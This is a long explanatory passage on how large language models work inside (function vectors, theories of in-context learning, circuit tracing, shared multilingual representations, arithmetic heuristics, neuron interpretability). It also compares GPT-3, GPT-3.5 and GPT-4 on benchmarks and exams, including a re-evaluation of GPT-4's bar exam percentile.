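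In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads out of 448 that had the largest effect across many tasks. If $A$ is this set of heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on task $t$, the function vector for the task is

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

The researchers then gave GPT-J a single word with no instruction or examples, and added the function vector about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with ten intact examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. Given the prompt *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*, GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect, so the vector probably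 triggers a calculation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, including four sizes of GPT-2. The top 2% of heads of each kind didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. However, heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other, so an experiment that removes induction heads may also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

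To avoid this, they switched off induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with over a billion parameters, switching off the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as switching off random heads, while switching off the function-vector heads reduced it substantially. This gap grew with model size. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models when the test was Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between early and late tokens.

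The two studies measured different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Induction heads are good at using repeated names and phrases to predict later tokens, while naming the opposite of a new word depends more on function vectors. Olsson and colleagues' measure was also about the same for models of very different sizes, whereas the few-shot gains in the GPT-3 experiments depended heavily on size.

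The two kinds of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism, though some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

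Finding these heads has since become easier. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how much each head's output differs from its expected average behaviour. This takes one run of the model per prompt and no shuffled prompts. When the researchers repeated the selection with different sets of prompts, at least seven of the ten heads, and sometimes all ten, stayed the same.

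### Recognising a task or learning it

There are two main theories of what in-context learning amounts to. Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, hold that the model infers which task the prompt comes from. They start from the idea that a hidden concept, such as a topic or a type of document, shapes each text in the training data. A good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the general formula, with $\tau$ for the hidden concept:

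$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\tau} p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a prompt contains *2 → 4*, *3 → 6* and *5 →*, and the task could be doubling or squaring, with squaring three times as common in the training text. The pair *2 → 4* fits both tasks, so it doesn't change the odds. The pair *3 → 6* fits doubling, but fits squaring only as a mistake. If such mistakes occur once in a hundred cases, this pair multiplies the odds of doubling by 99, from 1:3 to 33:1. Together, the two examples raise the probability of doubling from 25% to 97%. This would explain why a few examples can be enough, while fine-tuning takes thousands.

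Xie and colleagues showed that in-context learning arises when the training data is a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple text generators that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) notes that the result holds even when few-shot prompts differ from the training text, as they usually do. Real language is much more complicated than these generators, though later studies have relaxed some of the assumptions.

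The other theory is that the network runs a small learning algorithm on the examples as it processes the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can do this. Gradient descent is the step-by-step method by which pretraining adjusts parameters. Take a tiny model that predicts $y = Wx$ and starts with $W = 0$. With a step size $s$ and half the squared error as the loss, one step on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ gives

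$$W = s\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction for a new } x \text{ is} \quad \sum_i y_i \,(s\, x_i x)$$

With the examples above and a step size of 1/13, *W* becomes (4 × 2 + 6 × 3)/13 = 2, and the prediction for 5 is 10. The formula on the right has the same form as attention, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example outputs as values. It lacks only the exponential and the division that make the weights add up to 1. An attention layer without those two steps can therefore carry out the update while the network's own parameters stay fixed. This proves that such a layer can learn from a prompt, but not that GPT-3, which has full attention layers and was trained on text, does so in this way.

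The theories overlap. The hidden concept in the formula can be a writing style, but it can also be the number *W*, and inferring *W* from examples is a kind of learning. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any helpful hidden information as a concept, a definition so broad that it makes the inference theory hard to refute. A narrower version, in which the model can only recognise tasks from its pretraining, predicts that wrong answers in the examples should do little harm as long as the rest of the prompt identifies the task. They should do much more harm if the model learns the task from the examples.

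### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt had 16 examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be marked negative. Across six models, including GPT-3, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points and usually stayed well above the level without examples.

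Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in several setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. Min and colleagues also found little improvement beyond eight examples, which is easier to explain if the model is identifying a task than if it is learning one.

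Random labels are a mild test, however. With two possible labels, about half of them are correct, so they give no consistent evidence for a different rule. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with flipped labels, where each label consistently means its opposite. Where the models did better than chance with normal labels, flipping the labels usually made them significantly worse.

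Model size also matters. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with flipped labels. Small models ignored the flip and kept using *positive* and *negative* in the usual way. Large models could follow the flipped examples, even though they may well have learned the usual meanings more firmly. The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as *foo* and *bar*, so that only the examples showed which word went with which kind of review. The ability to learn these pairings also came mainly with size. Training models to follow instructions strengthened this ability, but it strengthened their use of the usual meanings more.

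These results count against the narrow version of the recognition theory, at least for large models, but are compatible with the broader one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) treats the response to flipped labels as Bayesian updating, in which the model's prior favors the labels' usual meaning and contrary examples outweigh it as they accumulate. On that view, large models would have to draw more evidence from each example, since their priors are stronger.

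How much the answers in the examples matter also depends on the task. When a film review is followed by *positive* or *negative*, the task is almost obvious, even if the label is wrong. When the input is a single English word, the task is less clear, because the user might want its opposite, its plural or its French translation. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on tasks of this second kind, using questions it had answered correctly with the examples intact. After they shuffled the example answers, it got only 39.1% right.

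## What writing, code and question answering share inside the network

A GPT model uses the same parameters to write a letter in French, write a Python program and answer a question about chemistry, but these tasks may still have little in common inside the network. The model could hold thousands of separate skills, with each prompt activating the few it needs. Or the tasks could use common parts, such as a single representation of *large* for every language. Induction heads are one such part, since they work on any repeated sequence. Improving a common part should improve many tasks at once, while adding a separate skill would improve only one. But a larger model may also improve on many tasks by learning more separate skills, so telling the two possibilities apart requires evidence from inside the network or from controlled training experiments, not just test scores.

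### One question in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for common parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. Their method, circuit tracing, is a way around a practical problem. A neuron, which here means one of the numbers inside a feed-forward part, often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward parts, built from 30 million "features". Most features are inactive on any given token, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. For each prompt, the researchers took four steps:

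1. They ran the prompt through the substitute, copying the attention weights from Claude and adding a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differed from Claude's.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the score of the next token, and discarded the weak links.
3. They labelled the remaining features by reading texts in which each one was active, and grouped those with related meanings.
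4. They went back to Claude itself, suppressed or strengthened a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

One prompt was *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*. The diagram linked Dallas to Texas, and Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered *Sacramento*, so its answer did depend on the intermediate step. The diagram also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so a shortcut was working alongside the two-step route.

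The researchers then asked the model for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. The three diagrams were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while a separate group tracked the language of the prompt and steered the output towards *big*, *grand* or *大*. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three diagrams.

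Researchers could change the operation, the word or the language without disturbing the other two. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Claude gave a synonym of *small* in the language of the prompt, even though the replacement features came from an English prompt. Replacing the features for *small* with those for *hot* produced the opposite of *hot* in each language, and swapping the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed about four times the features' normal strength to take effect, so it pushed the network well outside its usual range.

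To see how common such sharing is, the researchers recorded which features were active for paragraphs on many topics and for their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If two versions each activated 300 features and had 200 in common, the overlap would be 200/400, or 50%. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and English or French, which use a different script. The comparison covers only two models. Each model also needs its own set of features, so some of the difference could come from how well those features fit the model.

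Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that circuit tracing has serious limits. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes the attention weights as given and can't explain them. That matters for the example above, because the features for opposites seem to turn *small* into *large* partly by changing where attention goes. The method can also miss sharing, since two features with different labels may belong to the same mechanism, so the researchers regard the amount of generalisation they found as a lower bound.

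### A common representation for languages, code and sums

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method and extended it beyond human languages. They proposed that the early layers convert different kinds of input into a common representation, the middle layers process it, and the last layers convert the result back. They named the idea after a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses.

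Their main tool, the logit lens, takes the vector from a middle layer and converts it into token scores as if it had come from the last layer. The scores roughly show which token the vector is closest to at that point. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages. From layer 17 until almost the end of the network, the vectors were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. They were closer to the Chinese word only in the last layers.

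The common representation doesn't have to be English. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM's training text was more evenly divided among languages, and its middle layers weren't clearly closer to any one language, yet a sentence and its translation still had similar vectors there. Consistent with this, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude's middle layers used multilingual features, but with stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

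Python code gave similar results. In the middle of a list such as `[1.0, 2.0,` the next token should be another number, but Llama 2's middle layers gave a raised probability to *and*, the word an English writer might put there. This held across 6,923 commas in a collection of short programs. When the model was about to fill in a function's argument, the middle layers were closer to the argument's name, such as *start* or *end*, than to the number or variable the program needed. In arithmetic, the vector for *5+3* resembled the one for *five plus three* and, to a lesser degree, the one for *two plus six*, which has the same value but uses different numbers.

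Wu and colleagues intervened in the common representation to test whether models use it, which resemblance alone can't prove. They gave the models incomplete equations such as `4=1+`, which should continue with 3. Using English sentences whose next word should be *three* or *two*, they calculated the difference between the vectors for the two numbers in a middle layer, then used it to shift the equation's vector from three towards two. If this worked, the model would write 2 and then have to add `+1` to correct the equation, giving `4=1+2+1`. With the most effective shift strength, this happened in more than 90% of 846 equations. The change from 3 to 2 is the stronger evidence, because the shift came entirely from English words. The added `+1` is weak evidence, because it is the correct continuation once the model has written 2.

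For code, the researchers used Python's `range` function, which produces a series of whole numbers. A programmer can write `range(8)`, with only an end point, or `range(0, 8)`, with a start as well. In 159 places where a program had the short form, they added the vector for *start* minus the vector for *end* just after the opening bracket. Llama 2 switched to the long form in up to 67% of cases. In a third test, the English words *good* and *bad* changed the tone of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as words from those languages did.

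These experiments show that English words can influence the model's output in code and arithmetic, so the representations must overlap. Some of what the middle layers represent may still be specific to certain inputs. The 67% is the best result over a range of strengths, and the similarity between sums in digits and sums in words nearly disappeared in the later layers. Two tasks can also share a representation and still need different calculations afterwards.

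### Addition without a general method

Arithmetic is a good case for studying the network's calculations because the right procedure is known. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude answers *36+59* and found two routes working at the same time. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, not the two routes they had traced.

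The route for the final digit depended on a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers found that many other texts activated it, including many that didn't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations, in which a period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In a line of code with the expression `(4 + 5) * 3`, similar features supplied the 9 as an intermediate result, and the model then wrote 27.

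In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied several open models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, and found that a small set of neurons performed most of the computation in simple arithmetic. Each of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, for example, and raise the scores of numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but more rules raise the score of the correct number than of any other. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one kind of rule, the models did worse on the sums it applied to. They called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from both a general algorithm and a memorised list of sums.

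The two studies are more compatible than their emphasis suggests. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 is a narrow rule, and a full table of such rules needs 55 entries, one for each pair of digits. The feature does only one small calculation, but the model uses it wherever that calculation is needed, whether in a sum, a table or a list of references. A model can therefore have widely shared parts and still lack a general method of addition. This may also be why GPT-3 did well on three-digit sums and badly on four-digit ones, since a collection of rules for short numbers doesn't automatically extend to longer ones the way knowing how to carry does.

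### What code does for other tasks

If tasks use the same parts of the network, training on one should help with others. This is easy to test with programming, because researchers can include code in the training text or leave it out while keeping other conditions the same.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of prose and code. Compared with training on prose alone, their best recipe raised scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language by 8.2% and scores on factual knowledge by 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54. Performance on programming tests rose twelvefold. Reasoning scores were highest when about a quarter of the training text was code. Factual knowledge scores fell as the share of code grew, perhaps because code displaced articles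 containing the facts.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used two designs to separate the effect of more code from the effect of less prose. One replaced some of the prose with code, and the other added code while keeping the amount of prose fixed. More code made the models better at mathematics and at translating sentences into formal notation, but it could also make them worse at tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

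Code therefore seems to help most with tasks that resemble it in requiring exact structure. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* by further training existing models on damaged programs. Damaging the code's structure generally did more harm than damaging its meaning, particularly on mathematics and programming tests. Pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, could work as well as real code. These effects are modest, and the pretraining studies used models far smaller than GPT-3. The gains in ordinary language would probably have been larger if reasoning were one general skill that programming trains.

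### A transformer trained on text and then frozen

A more extreme version of the idea is that training on text builds machinery that is useful for any kind of data. Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the attention and feed-forward parts and trained only new input and output steps, the position markers and some numbers that rescale the vectors, about 0.1% of the parameters. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, evaluating nested lists of operations and classifying proteins.

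The frozen GPT-2 recognised 98.0% of the digits, compared with 99.1% for a transformer trained in full on the task, and it performed about as well as full training across the seven tasks. But a frozen transformer with random parameters and no training on text still recognised 91.7% of the digits, so much of the result came from the design of the network and the small trained parts. Pretraining on text made a clearer difference in remembering strings of bits, where the frozen GPT-2 scored 100% and the random network 75.8%.

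Later work weakened the claim further. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Sweep Your Learning Rate under the Rug* that the original comparison had not tuned the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. With well-chosen rates, the frozen models no longer matched the best alternatives. Models pretrained on text matched or beat models trained from scratch on every task, but only when the researchers let all the parameters change. Pretraining on text thus gives the network a good starting point for other kinds of data, but the network still has to adapt to each kind.

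### Specialised neurons in a general network

Circuit tracing replaces neurons with features because researchers believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, though several studies from late 2026 dispute this. If most neurons did, tasks would share neurons throughout the network, but the sharing would be uninteresting because the same neuron would serve unrelated tasks.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons had some connection with the fact.

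A neuron that represents one concept can still be used in many tasks. For example, one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raises the score of the token *John* both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A question about computer security and a question about the Bible use the same neuron because both answers contain the same name. Shone and Dunlap's finding is evidence against neurons mixing arbitrary concepts, but it is consistent with different tasks sharing neurons.

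In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

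In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a test that doesn't depend on labels. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they measured in another Qwen model. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the active neurons hardly mattered for any one prediction. That model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. The test left out a block that every token passes through. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that, with that block included, the test kept about 18% of the neurons.

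The same author repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for a token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Neither study compared different tasks, so they can't show how many of those neurons a model uses for both poems and programs.

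The evidence as a whole favours a network of many small, specialised parts that a wide range of tasks can use. Suppose a user asks in French for the year of the journal's 36th volume. The first and last layers would handle the French, features in the middle would represent the journal much as they do for an English question, and the narrow rule for 6 and 9 would help produce the last digit of the year. If training improved the model's representation of journals, the answer could improve in every language. If the rule for 6 and 9 were missing, the model could get this volume's year wrong and still get the next one right. A network like this can become more general quickly, because many tasks can use each new part, but it can also have gaps that are hard to predict from the tasks it already does well.

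## What GPT-4 could do that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not

GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3 on exam questions, short programs and mathematical word problems, but it unexpectedly scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on two English exams.

### Scores on five benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores below come from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which used the GPT-4 base model for these tests. The GPT-3 scores come from earlier papers, including the ARC and WinoGrande results of Brown and colleagues, and the prompts were not always the same.

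| Test | Task | Score from guessing | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | 25% | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% | 5 |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function from a description | 0% | 0% (smaller versions only) | 48.1% | 67.0% | None |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems with several steps | Near 0% | No comparable score | 57.1% | 92.0% | 5, with written working for GPT-4 |
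| ARC-Challenge | School science questions, usually four options | About 25% | 51.5% | 85.2% | 96.3% | 50 for GPT-3, 25 for the others |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two nouns fits a sentence | 50% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 50 for GPT-3, 5 for the others |

MMLU is the broadest of the five. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled its 15,908 questions, many from practice papers for exams such as the American medical licensing exam (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Non-specialists recruited online got 34.5% right. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on the scores of the top 5% of real exam candidates and partly on educated guesses. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance, between 24.9% and 26.0%, and only the largest did clearly better. That model got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It could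 state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed *(1 + 1) × 2 =* with 3.

Guessing makes the low scores look better than they are. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its score is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, GPT-3 answered 25% of the questions without guessing, GPT-3.5 60% and GPT-4 82%. GPT-3.5 therefore made more than half of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as it did on HumanEval and ARC.

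GPT-4's MMLU score was also well above what forecasters had expected. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, cites an expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla had already scored 67.6% in early 2022, and GPT-4 beat the forecast by 23 points three months early. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine translations of the questions in 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh, Latvian and Swahili, it scored higher than the best earlier models, including Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, did in English, as one would expect if much of its knowledge doesn't depend on the language of the question.

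*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems written by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing ones. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. A program runs the model's function on an average of 7.7 test cases per problem, and the model gets credit only if the function passes all of them.

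The GPT-3 score of zero comes from models with up to 12 billion parameters, not from the full 175-billion-parameter model. When Chen and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model further on public Python code, it solved 28.8% of the problems, so the lack of code in training held GPT-3 back at least as much as its size. Scores on this test also vary widely between studies. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists both 67% and 82% for GPT-4, and 68.9% for GPT-3.5. Comparing the lower GPT-4 score with a GPT-3.5 score from a different study would make GPT-3.5 look better at programming.

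### How much of the GSM8K gain came from the prompt

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six.

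Cobbe and colleagues tested GPT-3 only after further training on 7,500 of the problems, which is why the table has no GPT-3 score. From the results for different model sizes, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of the test problems. Seventeen months later, GPT-4 solved 92%, almost certainly with far fewer parameters. The estimate applied only if the training method stayed the same, and the paper also described a better method, in which a second model picked the best of 100 attempted solutions. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

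The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is less clear than it looks in the table. OpenAI marks only GPT-4's score as a chain-of-thought result, meaning the prompt led the model to write out its working before the answer. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, solved 53.3% of the problems when it gave only the answer and 95.4% when it wrote out its working. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports 77.4% for GPT-3.5, which would shrink GPT-4's lead from 35 points to about 15.

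OpenAI had also included some of GSM8K's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data. It recommended treating the 92% score as between a true few-shot result and the result of training specifically for the test.

### The exams

OpenAI also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a range of exams written for people. The table shows some of the results, with estimated percentiles among human test takers in brackets. American school students take Advanced Placement (AP) exams for university credit, and applicants to graduate school take the Graduate Record Examination (GRE).

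| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th, disputed) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE verbal, out of 170 | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE quantitative, out of 170 | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE writing, out of 6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP Chemistry, out of 5 | 2 (22nd–46th) | 4 (71st–88th) |
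| AP English Language, out of 5 | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

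The exams were recent public exams or practice exams from study books that OpenAI bought. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained worked examples with explanations, and the model wrote an explanation before it chose an answer. For written questions, the prompt gave the task as a plain instruction. One or two paid graders with relevant experience marked the essays, and OpenAI marked the other written answers using the official guidelines. OpenAI then combined the scores for each part into an overall score, following the real exam's method as closely as it could. GPT-4 did about as well on the multiple-choice parts before its training on human feedback as it did afterward.

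OpenAI tried out its prompts on one set of exams and reported results from another, which guards against prompts that happen to suit one exam. One flaw in the procedure was that for many exams the program took GPT-4's answer from its explanation, but prompted GPT-3.5 separately for the answer letter. OpenAI thought this had minimal effect.

The gains were large in law, medicine and science, and in the multiple-choice parts of admission tests. Scores on the essay-based English exams didn't improve at all. Results in mathematics were mixed. GPT-4 scored respectably in calculus, where most problems have a standard method. On the AMC 10, a contest for school students whose problems usually require them to find a method, it answered 5 of 25 questions correctly, which is what random guessing among five options would give on average.

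Programming had a similar divide. On Leetcode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved 12, 8 and none. The Codeforces ratings need careful reading because they are averages over simulated contests, and a model got a rating of zero for any contest in which it solved nothing, which happened about half the time. GPT-4's best rating in a single contest was around 1,300, compared with 1,000 for GPT-3.5.

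The difference was smaller on ordinary requests than on the exams. OpenAI asked people to compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy, which the company designed to be difficult for its models. GPT-4 still made up facts and made errors in simple reasoning.

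### *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*

Exams can't show whether a model can combine skills in ways nobody has tested before. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research tried to find out using an early, text-only version of GPT-4. They made up tasks that they thought were unlikely to be in its training data.

Researchers asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, in verse, with a rhyme in every line. It wrote a poem that followed Euclid's proof. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams with coordinates and shapes. The drawing was crude but recognisable. When they removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it placed the horn on the head. In a third test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.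 GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to support the laptop, with the bottle and nail on top.

The paper also lists many failures. When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it got 58% of single-digit problems such as *7 × 4 + 8 × 8* right, though it did much better when it wrote out the steps. It failed to write a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first and still made grammatical sense. A writer has to think of the last line of such a poem before settling on the first, but the model produces its text one token at a time. The researchers concluded that it was poor at tasks that need planning ahead. They also found that it made things up and could not learn from experience.

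Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence. Their evidence is weak support for such a broad claim. They chose the examples themselves, and a striking example doesn't show how often the model would succeed on similar tasks. They acknowledged that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests, because the version they used was never public and differed from the one OpenAI released. Their employer, Microsoft, was also OpenAI's largest investor. The examples do show that GPT-4 could sometimes combine skills from distant fields, such as number theory and verse, which exam scores would not show.

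### The bar exam claim

The best-known result in OpenAI's report was that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers. Half the marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written answers. Three months before GPT-4's release, Bommarito and Katz (2022) had found in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with the best prompt they tried, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted that a language model would soon pass that part. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly. Its scaled scores were 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice part and 140 on the written part, for a total of 298.

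Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, first asked where the percentile came from. OpenAI gave no source for it, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. An early draft by the people who ran the test for OpenAI mentioned a chart, generally available online, from "a recent exam administration". The best-known such charts are from Illinois, and the February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

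But most people who sit the bar exam in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The main sitting is in July, and GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart.

July candidates also include some repeaters, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average on the multiple-choice part is 143.8. The exam board scales the written part to match, so their average total should be about 287.6. The spread of total scores isn't public. Martínez worked it out from New York's pass mark and pass rate on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 was therefore

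$$\frac{298 - 287.6}{35} \approx 0.30$$

standard deviations above the average, which is the 62nd percentile.

The last comparison was with people who passed. Most states that use the exam require 270 points, and about 31% of first-time candidates fall below that. Without them, the share of candidates below GPT-4 is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

or the 45th percentile. The paper's abstract has the 48th percentile instead, which is the figure in its tables for a score of 300 rather than 298.

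| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, total | GPT-4, total | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, written part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 2nd | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
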